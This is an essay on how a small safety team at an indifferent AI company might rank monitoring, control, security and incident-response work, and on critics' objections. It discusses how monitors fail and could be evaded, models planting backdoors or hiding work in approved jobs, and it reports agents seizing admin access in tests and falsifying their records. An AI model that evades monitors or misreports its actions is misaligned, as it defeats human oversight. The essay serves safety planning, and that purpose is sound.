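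Outsiders can't settle this. Both sides agree about the Signal chats and Wang's email access, but disagree about whether anyone passed on secrets and whether the rules were clear. Wiblin argues that three different weak reasons, given at the same hour, look like pretexts. Later reporting on the leak investigation makes it plausible that OpenAI instead suspected a leak it couldn't prove and lost trust in the people closest to the suspect. That would still be bad for safety work, because safety staff have ordinary outside contacts that make them easy to suspect.

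In an earlier case, in 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner after a leak investigation and dismissed a second researcher, Pavel Izmailov, at the same time, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

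In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies on 8 October, Korbak and colleagues made three requests:

- that OpenAI keep its promise to embed outside auditors and not use the firings as a reason to limit them;
- that it stop pursuing developments that make models harder to monitor;
- that it support open discussion between its safety staff and outsiders, with clear rules on how they may work together.

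OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, in November. That partly meets the first request, but the company had said on 9 October that it was already finalising such contracts. In response to the second request, it agreed that preserving monitorability needs a commitment from the whole industry, but agreeing to that is weaker than stopping. Its statement included no new rules on working with outsiders.

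The dismissals reduced OpenAI's safety capacity. Korbak had been investigating why Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor, and Wang helped lead the work on safety cases. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise concerns. He has a stake in the dispute, but the fear would be reasonable even if OpenAI's account is entirely true, since nobody there knows what the three did wrong.

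Anthropic's deal with METR is an example of such a rule. Under it, employees should share information with METR unless it falls into a listed category, such as model architectures. The ten could ask for a similar list. Until they have one, they should talk to outsiders only on channels the company has approved and leave disappearing messages off, even though Korbak calls them basic good practice across Silicon Valley. If they have access they no longer need, they should also keep asking in writing until somebody removes it.

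### Do companies fear losing talent?

Wiblin thinks pressure on AI companies has worked remarkably well given how little effort people have put into it. He attributes this to the many people in the companies who want to do the right thing, and to executives' fear that staff will decide they are working for the bad guys, which would make it harder to hire and keep talent. He urges employees to object loudly, and sometimes to quit and speak out.

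The disputes over gagging clauses fit his theory well, since any engineer considering a job offer will care about the contract. But nearly every successful protest also went through the press, so it is hard to tell whether companies gave in because they feared losing staff or because they feared bad headlines.

Companies also conceded less as the stakes grew. By Wiblin's own account, Anthropic responded to criticism of its draft federal bill by offering only to let states set standards for evaluators and regulate kill switches, but still would not let them halt training. Google, which had given way to its staff in 2018, dismissed employees in 2024 for joining office protests over its work with Israel, according to Lebanon24's *واشنطن بوست*.

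Threatening to resign doesn't give ten safety staff leverage at a company that doesn't want them. An executive may see their departure as a way to save ten salaries and free some chips for other teams. He may also stop hiring people like them.

The theory could still hold for the people the company does want. If 9% of its 1,000 researchers shared the worry, as at OpenAI, that would be 90 people, and no executive would lightly lose that many in the middle of a race. The true number at a careless company is probably lower, because worried researchers tend to choose other employers. Their bargaining power may also be shrinking. If agents did the work of another 3,100 researchers, the ratio OpenAI reported in August, those 90 people would supply only about 2% of the company's research labour. People who direct agents are harder to replace than that figure suggests, but a threat to leave will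 probably matter less each year.

This makes ordinary conversations with the people who train the models more valuable than they look. It would help a good deal if a dozen respected pre-training engineers knew what the monitor had caught and would be annoyed if somebody switched it off. The ten don't need to recruit them to a cause.

### When to speak up and when to go

Staying quiet is the right default for most of the ten's work, since protesting over small matters uses up goodwill that the monitors depend on. Silence becomes a mistake when it turns into agreement. If a manager asks one of the ten to approve a statement she believes is false, she should refuse in writing, because her signature may be the main thing the company wanted from her.

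Open objection inside the company is most likely to work when it concerns one decision and comes from several teams, including some that build the product. A public letter is safer than protesting alone but easier for executives to ignore. It may still be worth signing to find out who else signs.

Leaving makes sense once the person's work no longer protects anyone, for instance because the company has cut off her access to the logs or moved its best model to a project she can't see. It also makes sense if her skills would do more good elsewhere. A former insider who joins an outside research group can help the remaining nine more than she would with a resignation letter that few people read. She knows which tools they could install and which would break on the company's systems, and she can build for them without revealing anything confidential.

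Someone who decides to leave also has to choose whether to say why. Most of the people Shlegeris talked to left without directly criticising the company, so it lost their work but faced no pressure. A public explanation is harder on the person leaving and, as Sharma's shows, may change nothing. It is more likely to work when the person can point to evidence that is already public, as Coxon could.

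## What should such a team do first with only months left?

Twenty people who stay at the company have 120 person-months to work with in the next six months, which is not enough for everything worth doing. *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, asks what an AI company should do if AI could replace its best researchers within two or three years. To help choose among actions, Hobbhahn wanted somebody to set a safety budget, list the actions it would cover, and estimate how much risk they would remove. He thought even rough guesses would be informative.

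### Scoring the options

A measure helps only if it works, the company adopts and keeps it, and nobody else would have done it anyway. The team can estimate each of these, multiply them, and divide by the labour:

*benefit per person-month = risk removed × chance the company adopts and keeps it × chance nobody else would do it ÷ person-months*

Let 100 points stand for all the catastrophic risk from the company's AI. Suppose a system that reviews agents' work after the fact would remove 12 points, has a 70% chance of surviving, and has an 80% chance of never being built without the team. By building it, the team can expect to remove 12 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 6.7 points. If the work takes 36 person-months, that is about 1.9 points for every ten person-months.

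The table scores seven measures this way, using illustrative inputs that nobody has measured. A real team should use its own estimates.

| Measure | Risk removed if it works | Adopted and kept | Nobody else would do it | Person-months | Points per ten person-months | Same, if adoption odds halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident plans and a tested way to stop all agents | 5 | 50% | 80% | 6 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
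| Reviewing agents' work afterwards | 12 | 70% | 80% | 36 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Fewer people with access to weights, alerts on outgoing data | 8 | 60% | 40% | 12 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Inoculation prompts and checks on graders | 5 | 60% | 60% | 12 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Documented cases of the company's own models misbehaving | 10 | 25% | 80% | 20 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| A monitor that blocks agents' actions | 20 | 15% | 90% | 30 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
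| Research on a model people could trust | 25 | 10% | 60% | 60 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Weight security gets only 40% in the fourth column because the company's security engineers might secure the weights anyway. The blocking monitor would reduce risk more than any other safeguard here, but it slows engineers down, so they would probably get rid of it. Research on a trustworthy model could achieve the most, but only if the company chose that model over a faster one.

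If the odds of adoption halve for every measure, the order stays the same and the team achieves half as much. The order changes when the odds fall for only one measure. If a reorganisation halves the odds for weight security alone, it drops from third place to sixth, below the blocking monitor. Halving the odds for reviewing agents' work alone moves it from second to fifth. The incident plans drop only from first to second, so the team can start on them without first agreeing on how receptive the company is.

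All seven measures would take 176 person-months, and the team has 120. The top five take 86. If the team also reserves 24 for emergencies, it has ten left, which is enough to design the blocking monitor but not to build it.

One weakness of the scores is that they are averages, while the early work on a large project often achieves the most. If a basic review system covering the riskiest agents took 12 person-months and removed half of the 12 points, it would score 2.8. The remaining 24 person-months would score 1.4, which is less than either weight security or the training changes. The team should therefore build the basic review system first, then do weight security and the training changes, and then return to the rest of the review system.

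The measures also affect each other. A team that already reviews agents' work will come across cases of misbehaviour without searching for them. If this halves the work of documenting misbehaviour, the score for that measure doubles to 2.0.

A ranking like this also favours safe, modest projects. One reader of *Ten people on the inside* pointed out that alignment plans vary so much in usefulness that the best plan may succeed in only a minority of possible futures. That is a fair reason to keep a long shot on the list, but research on a trustworthy model would need a 40% chance of adoption, rather than 10%, to score as well as documenting misbehaviour. A team that assigns two or three people to that research should recognise that it is a long shot.

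### What the published plans assume

Most published plans are written for companies that want advice. Hobbhahn's plan assumes a company that expects to build human-level AI by 2027 and promises to carry out the plan as long as it causes no more than a three-month delay. He set two minimum requirements. By the time an AI can replace a top researcher, the company must protect its model weights to at least RAND's SL4, the level meant to stop most operations by state-backed groups. The first AI that greatly speeds up safety research must also not be scheming successfully.

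He gives the highest priority to keeping models' reasoning readable, monitoring their reasoning and actions closely, developing control measures, understanding scheming, building better tests and improving security. Interpretability (understanding a model's internal workings), published safety plans and a safety-first culture come next. He assumes the leaders are trustworthy enough to use their first highly capable AI for safety research.

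Several of these items are impossible without such leaders. SL4 requires a security team that can overrule its colleagues. Hobbhahn would also accept doubling the cost of ordinary use, and up to five times the cost in high-stakes cases, to keep a model's reasoning understandable. If serving customers made up half of Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of 2026, doubling that cost would have added about $4.5 billion, which no small team at an indifferent company will get.

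Monitoring is the most practical option for such a team. Hobbhahn calls it very cost-effective and neglected, and he would monitor the company's own agents before ordinary chatbots. A *linear probe*, a simple formula that detects signs of a particular behaviour in a model's internal activity, uses so little compute that he thinks a company could run thousands at once. The work is in collecting good examples and setting thresholds that don't raise too many false alarms, which a small team can do without anyone's help.

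A reply to Hobbhahn's post broadly supported the plan but criticized "an unwarranted amount of doom mentality", citing his claim that any plan without the top layer would very likely end in catastrophe. If Hobbhahn is right, the ten won't achieve much by delivering only half of the top layer, but if the reply is right, that half would still be worth having.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, thinks in terms of a playbook instead of a plan. A plan fails if one essential step fails, but each play in a playbook helps a little even if it only partly succeeds and people neglect the others. His four plays are alignment research, standards and monitoring, a successful but careful AI company, and information security. He disclosed that his wife is Anthropic's president and co-founder, which is relevant to the third play.

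A careless company rules out that play by definition, and standards depend mostly on governments and other companies. But Karnofsky thinks a handful of very good security people could make a large difference, and that a single convincing demonstration of a model hiding its aims could strengthen the case for standards. His approach suits the ten better than Hobbhahn's because it doesn't require anyone to be in charge. However, it doesn't tell them what to do first, since he suggests that most people choose among the plays by personal fit.

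*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes a situation very close to this one. Its plans run from A to E as support for safety declines. In Plan D, a small internal team uses limited compute to get the company's AI systems to do safety research and to prepare for a *handoff*, the point at which people let AI systems take over most of the research and decisions. In Plan E, almost nobody is working on the problem, and the priority is to build political will. Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, and concludes that most effort should go into Plans C and D. These are one researcher's estimates, but the order of the risks seems reasonable.

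Greenblatt and Shlegeris both want the team to prepare for models that people can defer to, but the table above gives that work the lowest score. The disagreement is partly about timing, because the table uses today's labour costs.

### What to do now and what to leave for later

The draft technical roadmap accompanying *AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, is mostly for a responsible company with a lead of one to twelve months, but it also considers a team that can't stop its company from training more capable models. Such a team may do better to wait for those models before finishing its research on handoff, because they will arrive anyway and can do more of the work.

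One of the roadmap's estimates assumes that if AI speeds up capabilities research by some factor, it speeds up safety research by that factor to the power of 0.6. Safety research would go 1.9 times faster when capabilities research goes 3 times faster, and 5.1 times faster when capabilities research goes 15 times faster. The average safety speedup over that stretch is about 3 times.

If the team of 20 worked three times faster during its last two months, it would do six months of work at today's speed (20 × 2 × 3 = 120 person-months). The 60 person-months of research on a trustworthy model would take only 20, and its score would rise from 0.3 to 0.8. The roadmap's figures are guesses for a company that supports safety work, so a team short of compute should expect less. Even so, it makes sense to postpone work that assistants will soon do well.

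The team should start early on work that AI agents can't speed up. An agent can write a monitor overnight, but it can't persuade a manager to share logs. If the team wants to know whether the agents' behaviour in June is unusual, it needs records from the spring. A change to training has to be ready before the training run starts. Hobbhahn points out that some security measures take years to develop and won't exist in time unless the company starts before they seem necessary. The team should also ask the company not to retire the older model that the team trusts as a monitor.

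The team should spend its early weeks on permissions, records and safeguards for the AI assistants, because if monitoring starts a month after the assistants do, nobody can vouch for that month of their work.

The roadmap also ranks what a misaligned AI might do before handoff, which helps in deciding which agents to monitor first. It ranks planting a backdoor in the next model highest, followed by sabotaging safety research, gaining political influence and escaping. A backdoor here is a hidden change that makes the next model serve the current model's aims. On this view, the basic review system should first cover agents that write training code or training data, then the safety team's own agents, and then the rest of the company.

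While the team waits for better AI assistants, it can write down the research it wants them to do. Hobbhahn wondered, without having thought it through, whether researchers with little time should write a hundred project proposals for AI systems to carry out instead of running many experiments themselves. The earlier evidence on AI assistants gives the idea some support, since agents did well with clear measures of success and badly without them. A proposal that includes a good test is therefore much more useful than a title alone.

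*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also plans for uncertainty about dates. Because powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, it aims for an "anytime" approach to safety, so that developers have protections ready if it comes early. For a small team, this means finishing a crude version of each safeguard before improving any of them.

### How the order depends on the company's rivals

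If the careless company leads the field, its weights are the most valuable to steal. Suppose weight security then removes 12 points instead of 8. Its score rises from 1.6 to 2.4, above the full system for reviewing agents' work. A thief gains less if several rivals have equally good models. If weight security then removes only 4 points, its score drops to 0.8 and it falls to sixth.

The case for long-term research changes even more. When the careless company is one of several equals, people at better-supported companies can do most of the research on trustworthy models. If the chance that nobody else would do this research falls from 60% to 20%, its score drops below 0.1 and the team should not work on it. When the careless company is in the lead, outsiders can do much of the work and pass it on to the team. If they do three quarters of it, the team has 15 person-months of work left and the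 research scores 1.0, the same as documenting misbehaviour.

A responsible company in the lead could even stop building more capable models, let its rivals overtake it, and put everything into safety research for them to use. The roadmap discusses this option but says chief executives are unlikely to allow it. It adds that rivals might well fail to put the research into practice, but warns that a company could use this argument as an excuse not to stop. If a careless rival took the lead, its ten safety staff would be the ones who could get the research adopted, provided it arrived in a form they could use.

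For a team with two weeks to spare, the most usable things are probably these:

- test suites that run on any model through a standard interface;
- sets of training documents, with measurements of how much they reduce a model's capability;
- prompts for monitors, with the rate of false alarms for each;
- code that one engineer can install and switch off again.

Methods that depend on another company's private software are much harder to use. So are probes trained on a different model, because the team would have to retrain them. Outsiders can avoid many of these problems by developing their methods on several open models of different designs. If they have written permission, the insiders can help by describing in general terms what their systems can accept.

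Evidence is harder to bring in from outside. A reader of *Ten people on the inside* noted that a very irresponsible company might stop its staff from studying or publishing risks, and might also distrust outside research. The reader wasn't sure how to reconcile the two. One answer is for outsiders, whom the company can't stop, to publish a test on open models. The team can then run the same test on the company's model and show the result only to colleagues.

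The team may not know which situation it is in. Another reader observed that companies keep important information about their capabilities private, so it is hard for one company to tell whether another is far ahead. Reviewing agents' work and preparing for incidents are useful either way, which is another reason to start with them.

### Guarding against the worst outcomes

A commenter on Shlegeris's post suggested that if the safety measures and the alignment research look out of reach, the ten staff should put some effort into fail-safe measures. These could prevent failures that seem exceptionally bad, even though they wouldn't make things go well. The commenter wasn't sure this was realistic.

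One option is to audit how the company's chips are used. The roadmap treats a *rogue internal deployment*, in which AI agents run on the company's own machines without monitoring, as a step towards most of the harms it warns about. It rates this as more worrying than an escape because the company has so much compute, while an escaped model would have to find its own. At a company with 500,000 chips, an unregistered job using 0.1% of them would have 500, a third of what the safety team itself might get. A program could compare the chips in use with the list of approved jobs every hour and report any difference.

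Suppose the audit takes 3 person-months and removes 3 points, with a 70% chance of survival and a 90% chance that nobody else would build it. It would score 6.3, nearly twice as much as anything in the table. The audit doesn't make anyone's work harder, and managers may want it because it finds wasted chips. But it would mainly catch clumsy attempts. A more capable model might hide its work inside an approved job, and a team that treated a clean audit as proof of safety would be worse off than if it hadn't run one.

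The team can also rehearse stopping every agent at once. The people on call need to know which services depend on the agents, who may order a shutdown, and whether any agent can restart itself. A rehearsal on a quiet Sunday will reveal most of this and cause only some annoyance. The team should keep the shutdown controls where no agent has permission to change them.

The 100-point scale undervalues such work if the team counts every catastrophe as equally bad. Someone who thinks a permanent loss of control is ten times worse than a recoverable disaster should give each point of it ten times the weight. But the team has the least evidence that a measure would work against the worst outcomes.

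### Keeping capacity for an incident

The 24 person-months held back amount to four of the 20 people. These four can do work that is easy to drop, such as building the chip audit or trying to fool the team's own monitors, and switch when something goes wrong.

After an incident, leaders may accept measures they had refused for months. If the blocking monitor's odds of adoption rose from 15% to 60%, its score would rise from 0.9 to 3.6, the highest in the table. With the ten person-months of design work already done, the whole team could finish the remaining 20 in a month. If there is a 50% chance of such an incident within six months, and the team builds the monitor only if it happens, the expected score for the 30 person-months would still be 1.8 points for every ten, about the same as for reviewing agents' work.

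The chance to get a proposal accepted after an incident may be brief. OpenAI halted all use of the model behind the Hugging Face attack within five days of finding out, so a team that began writing its proposal only then would have missed most of the decisions. It is better to have three versions ready, asking for a day, a week and a month of engineers' time, each with a named owner and code that already runs. The smallest should be one that managers will leave in place once they have stopped worrying.

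The team also has to decide in advance what it would recommend if it found evidence of scheming. Hobbhahn wants developers to work out which evidence would lead them to do nothing, retrain the model or discard it. The executives in this scenario may never have that discussion, but the ten team members can write down their own answers and ask a few line managers to agree to them.

According to the roadmap, a company that catches its AI scheming should reconsider how it is using the model, tell the public, and keep records good enough to convince sceptics that nobody staged the incident. If possible, staff should keep the model from learning that they have caught it. The ten safety staff can't decide whether to tell the public, but they can save the records within the first hour and ask someone outside the team to reproduce the result.

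Engineers will probably want to train the behaviour away at once. The roadmap leaves open whether they should, because the model may only learn not to get caught, and the team would lose its best chance of finding further examples. It describes the case for retraining as stronger when the company has many different ways of detecting misbehaviour, or will keep using the model regardless. The second condition is likely at a careless company, so the ten should ask for an untouched copy of the original model to study, and use the test they kept in reserve on the retrained one.

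## Are the sceptics right that so few people cannot matter?

Every score in the previous section depends on a guess about whether the company would adopt a measure and keep it. Some people with experience of AI companies think such guesses are far too high. Shlegeris himself wrote in June 2026, in Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, that a few employees installing techniques that require little sacrifice from the company could still plausibly be an important source of risk reduction. But he was "less into this theory of change" than he had been, and more interested in pushing companies to make bigger sacrifices. He also worried that thinking from the company's point of view had biased him towards what people with weak influence can do.

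### Does anything useful leave colleagues undisturbed?

Rohin Shah's main objection to *Ten people on the inside* was that "approximately zero" useful measures leave everyone else's work undisturbed. He thought Shlegeris was vastly underestimating how complex production systems are and how many constraints their developers face. He later explained that he counted even pestering people for information as a disturbance. Another commenter agreed, and said such systems normally only just work. Engineers get something running and move on, so anyone who wants to change it has to offer a benefit that outweighs the risk of breaking it.

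A program that reads AI agents' logs illustrates the sceptics' point. If the company has 30 agent systems and each changes its log format twice a year, the program breaks more than once a week, and somebody has to explain each change to the safety team.

One reply was that Shah was generalising from Google, which has more complicated production systems than most companies, and that the ten would work mostly on models used internally. Shah conceded that he could imagine changing his mind if the company were enough of a do-ocracy, for example one willing to ignore laws. He also thought that reviewing the agents' work after the fact would make some people's jobs harder, but "probably not a ton".

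Shah seems right that almost every measure causes some disturbance, but the scenario allows a little annoyance, because Shlegeris asked for measures that are very easy to comply with. If each of those 60 format changes takes half an hour of a colleague's time, the program takes 30 hours a year from other teams. The five-minute daily rule considered at the start would take 83 hours a day. Shah's objection is much stronger against a monitor that blocks actions than against one that reads logs.

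### Ten ordinary researchers

A commenter called Zac thought Shlegeris far overestimated the influence and resources of safety staff at such a company. Shah agreed. He thought that ten very well-chosen people might achieve something, but that ten AGI safety researchers chosen at random probably wouldn't accomplish much, and he saw no reason to assume the group would be well chosen.

A commenter replying in the thread conceded most of this. They said at least some of the ten would need "serious hustle and political savvy", which they called atypical among AI safety people but not totally absent.

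The damage this does depends on how many such people the team needs. If one safety researcher in ten has the political skill, a random group of ten has a 65% chance of including at least one but only a 26% chance of including at least two. For a group of 20, the chances are 88% and 61%. One politically skilled member may be enough to get a log reader installed, but the team would lose most of its influence if that person left, so a team of 20 is much safer than a team of ten.

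People who stay at a careless company have chosen to put up with it, which may select for stubbornness more than tact. The team can also recruit for the skill it lacks. A former engineering manager who knows how the company schedules its launches might add more than another alignment researcher. The risk managers who became influential at the British bank did so through habits that other people could learn, such as putting colleagues' suggestions into their reports. But they had years to practise, and the ten safety staff may have only months.

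### The company may shut them out

A reader of Shlegeris's post warned of siloed information, a halt to hiring people like the ten, and a secret project. These dangers are likely to grow as the models improve, because a company has the most to hide when it has the most capable model.

A commenter on *Bronson Schoen's Shortform* thought that researchers at the leading companies can currently steer policy in good directions. The commenter expects that influence to shrink if Anthropic and OpenAI go public and become more like ordinary technology companies, even before AI automates the researchers' jobs.

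In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Shlegeris guessed that an employee's access to private information is worth about as much to him as a crystal ball that sees 2.5 months ahead. By that estimate, employees who lose their access don't fall very far behind as researchers, but they lose much more as safety staff because they can't monitor agents without reading their logs.

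One answer is to have allies in the teams that the company can't shut out. A commenter on Remmelt Ellen's post *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* argued that people who build more capable models may hear about projects that safety staff don't. A warning from an engineer is also harder to dismiss than one from someone whose whole job is safety. Another answer is to install safety measures early. A program that compares the chips in use with the list of approved jobs will still detect a large secret project, unless someone exempts the project or adds it to the list under a harmless name.

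These answers are only partial, because a leader who runs the project can do either. This seems the hardest objection about adoption to answer. The ten's work can still matter until the company shuts them out, but they can count on having an effect only for a limited time.

### Cheap measures and the most capable models

Even if the ten get everything they ask for, their measures may still fail when they matter most. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that a central difficulty is overseeing systems smarter than the people overseeing them, and that overseeing systems less smart than humans should not be very hard by comparison. Success with today's models is therefore weak evidence about later ones. A monitor that uses little compute usually relies on an older, weaker model to check a stronger one, and the gap between them may grow with every release.

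Supporters of AI control do not deny this. Orpheus16 writes in *All of Orpheus16's Comments + Replies* that Shlegeris and Greenblatt openly say they believe control will fail for sufficiently intelligent systems. A reader of Shlegeris's June post had a nearer-term worry. Many monitors are themselves software that a capable agent could attack. Companies also fairly often run versions of their models trained only to be helpful, and give them targets to hack under lighter monitoring. The reader wanted a set of cheap techniques that companies could easily install, but feared that better hacking would wipe out many of the gains. During one such hacking test at OpenAI, agents took administrator control of an internal service.

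The best reply is that the measures only have to work until AI systems have done enough safety research that people no longer need the measures. Shah, who doubts that the ten could install much, is optimistic on this point. In his reply objecting to the "doom mentality" of Hobbhahn's plan, he wrote that if the first AI to speed up alignment research reasons legibly and faithfully, and people monitor that reasoning, this would very likely ensure that it isn't scheming successfully. He left open what would happen afterwards. In *Putting up Bumpers*, Anthropic was similarly hopeful about existing techniques, but only under good conditions, which a careless company is unlikely to offer.

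Much of this disagreement is about when the danger comes. Suppose the dangerous period lasts two years. If the risk is the same every month and low-effort measures work for the first year, they cover half the risk. If the risk doubles every six months and the measures work only for the first six, they cover about 7%. Both figures are generous, since the measures may not work perfectly even while they last. They also don't account for the possibility that good safety research in the first months makes the later ones less dangerous, as the optimists hope.

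### If another company causes the disaster

Even if the ten safety staff do everything right, a rival company could still lose control of its own model. The sceptics are right that this limits what one team can achieve, but it is a much weaker argument against having such teams.

Shlegeris expects AI companies to impose a takeover risk of roughly 10% or 20% a year. If five companies each run an independent 10% risk in a given year, the chance that at least one of them causes a takeover is 41%. Making one company perfectly safe would lower this to 34%. If a small team at each of the five instead cut its own company's risk from 10% to 8%, the chance would also fall to 34%. Shlegeris recommended that every major developer have at least some staff who would work on misalignment with a minimal budget.

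Executives can use the same objection to refuse safety work, by arguing that any delay lets a worse company take the lead. Shlegeris calls the danger of holding back "inaction risk" and the danger from the company's own AI "action risk". The argument has some force against a six-month pause but almost none against a program that reads logs overnight, since running it doesn't delay the company.

### Do safety staff make a reckless company look responsible?

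Ellen thinks the ten would do harm. He gives four reasons why technical safety researchers should not work at DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic:

- Engineers keep making models more complex and connecting them to more outside systems, so safety methods can't catch up.
- Techniques for inspecting and aligning models help companies build products, and research on dangerous capabilities can inspire colleagues to create them.
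- Competition changes what companies want, and managers can order staff to do work they never signed up for.
- Looking serious about safety helps companies recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and sell to customers.

Others share parts of this view. In *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews with people in the field, a common criticism was that the AI safety movement had supported the leading companies and so contributed to a race between them, though the interviewees were not necessarily representative. In *Safeguarding the safeguards* (2023), Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh noted that alignment work has commercial as well as safety value, and advised governments to support specifically the kinds that reduce the risk of accidents or misuse. In *Stephen Fowler's Shortform*, Fowler argued that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI had helped the company "safety-wash"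 its product, and that the relationship seemed to have led people to work there, though he was unsure how important the safety-washing had been.

That last uncertainty applies to the whole argument. Nobody seems to have measured how many engineers joined a company, or how many lawmakers decided not to act against one, because it employed safety researchers. The effect is probably real, but it could be trivial or large.

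A staff member of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, replied to Ellen that a job at one of these companies, even outside safety, could be the best career step for some people. *Should you work at a frontier AI company* argues that a person in certain roles can reduce risk even if the company as a whole increases it. Another commenter thought that if worried people refuse these jobs, less skilled and less worried people will take them, and the company will still advertise its commitment to safety almost as convincingly.

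When someone asked whether it would be better to have less competent people in these jobs, Ellen answered that he would rather see less talented people join, and that treating this only as an individual decision can be limiting. He argued that if career advisers stopped recommending these jobs, a whole community would learn that the companies had broken their side of the bargain. *Devil's Advocate* goes further, arguing that conscientious people are no better than others at producing aligned AI, only more willing not to build it, and that they can't act on that willingness while working at a company that exists to build it.

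This objection works fairly well against someone who joins to train models and hopes to be a good influence, but badly against the ten safety staff. An indifferent engineer in the same post might be just as capable of building a monitor for the company's agents, but probably wouldn't bother.

The charge that safety work speeds the company up is weakest for work that capabilities teams won't do, and Schoen thinks the ten should prioritise that work. He points out that reward hacking is increasingly a problem for the people who want more useful models, so those people will work on it. He would have the ten avoid repeatedly adjusting training environments until the visible behaviour goes away, and gives inoculation prompting as a good example of research that commercial incentives might not have produced.

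Making the company more capable could also help safety. If extra capability brings diminishing returns, a stronger developer can put more resources into safety, as Shlegeris noted in his June post. But he was describing a developer that shares his worries, and he thinks the effect is weaker in practice because advances spread to rivals. There is little reason to expect this benefit at a careless company.

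The sceptics' hardest objection to answer is that safety staff may make the company look respectable. Schoen accuses OpenAI and Anthropic of publishing batches of misalignment incidents on Fridays to bury them. Another commenter asked why a company would bury reports it had no legal duty to publish. One answer was that publishing makes the company look responsible to people who care about safety, while choosing a quiet day limits the damage with everybody else. If so, honest incident reports from the ten staff could improve the company's reputation without changing its conduct.

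Staff who criticise their employer in public weaken this effect, but commenters in the same thread disagreed about whether any do. One had seen no meaningful criticism of OpenAI from its current employees. An employee who posts as leogao objected that he had made several specific criticisms, of a military contract, bad safety incentives, and alignment research he considers harmful on balance. The first commenter conceded the one about the contract. The ten have less protection than a well-known OpenAI researcher, but they can at least decline to appear at recruiting events.

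### The disagreement as a product

Apart from Ellen's, these objections all attack one of three quantities:

*share of the total risk removed = chance that a catastrophe, if one happens, starts at this company × chance that it is a failure cheap measures can stop × chance that the company adopts the measures and they hold*

The table gives inputs for an optimist and a sceptic. Each chance is the chance of an event given that the one before it has happened. The two figures in the middle row come from the example about timing, and the others are guesses. If five companies were equally likely to cause a catastrophe, the first row would be 20%.

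| Chance | Optimist | Sceptic | Optimist's figure ÷ sceptic's |
|---|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe starts at this company | 30% | 15% | 2 |
| Cheap measures can stop that kind of failure | 50% | 7% | 7 |
| The company adopts the measures and they hold | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| Share of the total risk removed | 9% | 0.2% | 43 |

The two sides' answers differ by a factor of about 43, and the second row contributes the most to the gap. If the sceptic accepted the optimist's figure for just one row, his answer would rise from 0.2% to 0.4% for the first row, 1.5% for the second or 0.6% for the third. Most of the argument under Shlegeris's post was about the third row, whether the ten could get anything installed, but how long cheap measures keep working against better models matters more.

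Real people's views don't match the columns exactly. Someone with roughly Shah's views would be pessimistic about adoption and optimistic about monitoring early systems. That person might enter 20% in the first row, 50% in the second and 20% in the third, which gives 2%. Someone who trusts the ten to get their way but thinks alignment is very hard might enter 20%, 7% and 60%, which gives 0.8%. So the person who is more pessimistic about adoption ends up with the higher estimate of the ten's chances.

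Multiplying the rows also points to a possible reason for Shlegeris's change of emphasis, which he said he would write more about. Cheap measures are more likely to be adopted (the third row) but stop fewer failures (the second row). Suppose an expensive measure could stop 30% of failures but had only a 5% chance of adoption. For the sceptic, this is about as good as the cheap measures (30% × 5% = 1.5%, against 7% × 20% = 1.4%). For the optimist, the cheap measures are better, since even an expensive measure that stopped 80% of failures and had a 15% chance of adoption would give 12%, against 30% for the cheap ones. So anyone who becomes more pessimistic about how many failures cheap measures can stop has a reason to start pushing for larger sacrifices.

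The harm Ellen describes has to be subtracted from the product. If the ten make the company look better and move faster, and this raises the total risk by 1% of its current level, the optimist still expects a gain of 8%, while the sceptic now expects a loss of about 0.8%. So her argument is decisive only for someone who, like Ellen, already expects little from the ten's measures.

Even the sceptic's 0.2% may not be negligible. Greenblatt puts the risk of a takeover at 75% when almost nobody works on the problem. Removing 0.2% of that risk lowers it by about 0.15 percentage points, which is a lot for ten people to achieve. The sceptic would have a stronger argument in saying that the same ten people would do more good elsewhere. One reader of Shlegeris's post asked whether they would, and concluded that it depends on the people.

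### What would change each side's mind

The middle row is most worth testing, and the ten staff could test it themselves. They can instruct the company's strongest model to secretly sabotage a set of tasks, ask the older model they trust to find the sabotage, and repeat this with each new release. If the older model catches 90% when the stronger one is a generation ahead and 85% when it is two ahead, the sceptic should accept that low-effort measures last longer than six months. If the rate instead drops from 90% to 40%, the optimist's estimate of a full year looks too long. The test may overstate the catch rate, because a model that sabotages on instruction may be clumsier than one that does so for its own reasons.

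The evidence from 2026 is mixed. OpenAI found that its existing review system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions in the Hugging Face incident, which supports the optimists. But the agents also falsified small parts of their records, and GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. This probably favours the sceptics slightly, because the monitoring problems came with the stronger model.

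The test for the third row is whether the team's measures survive. If the log reader is still running a year later, after a reorganisation and a change of manager, Shah's objection is much weaker. But if engineers have switched off half of what the team installed, Shlegeris's do-ocracy was wishful thinking. Being shut out is harder to observe, because the ten safety staff can't count projects they have never heard of. They can ask the people who allocate chips what the largest jobs are, and notice if the answers become vague.

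The first row changes with the market, because the ten matter more if their company overtakes its rivals and less if it falls well behind. Outsiders may struggle to tell which has happened, since they see only the models that companies choose to release.

Ellen's own test was whether researchers blow the whistle on the AI companies that employ them, and when he wrote his post he knew of none who had. A commenter replied that the models weren't dangerous yet, and that whistleblowers would come forward once they were. Events in the summer of 2026 partly tested that prediction. The public saw mostly resignations, open letters and anonymous remarks to reporters, which was more than Ellen expected but less than the commenter predicted. At a careless company, the ten would have more reason to take Ellen's side seriously if executives kept mentioning them to lawmakers and job candidates while turning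 down their requests.
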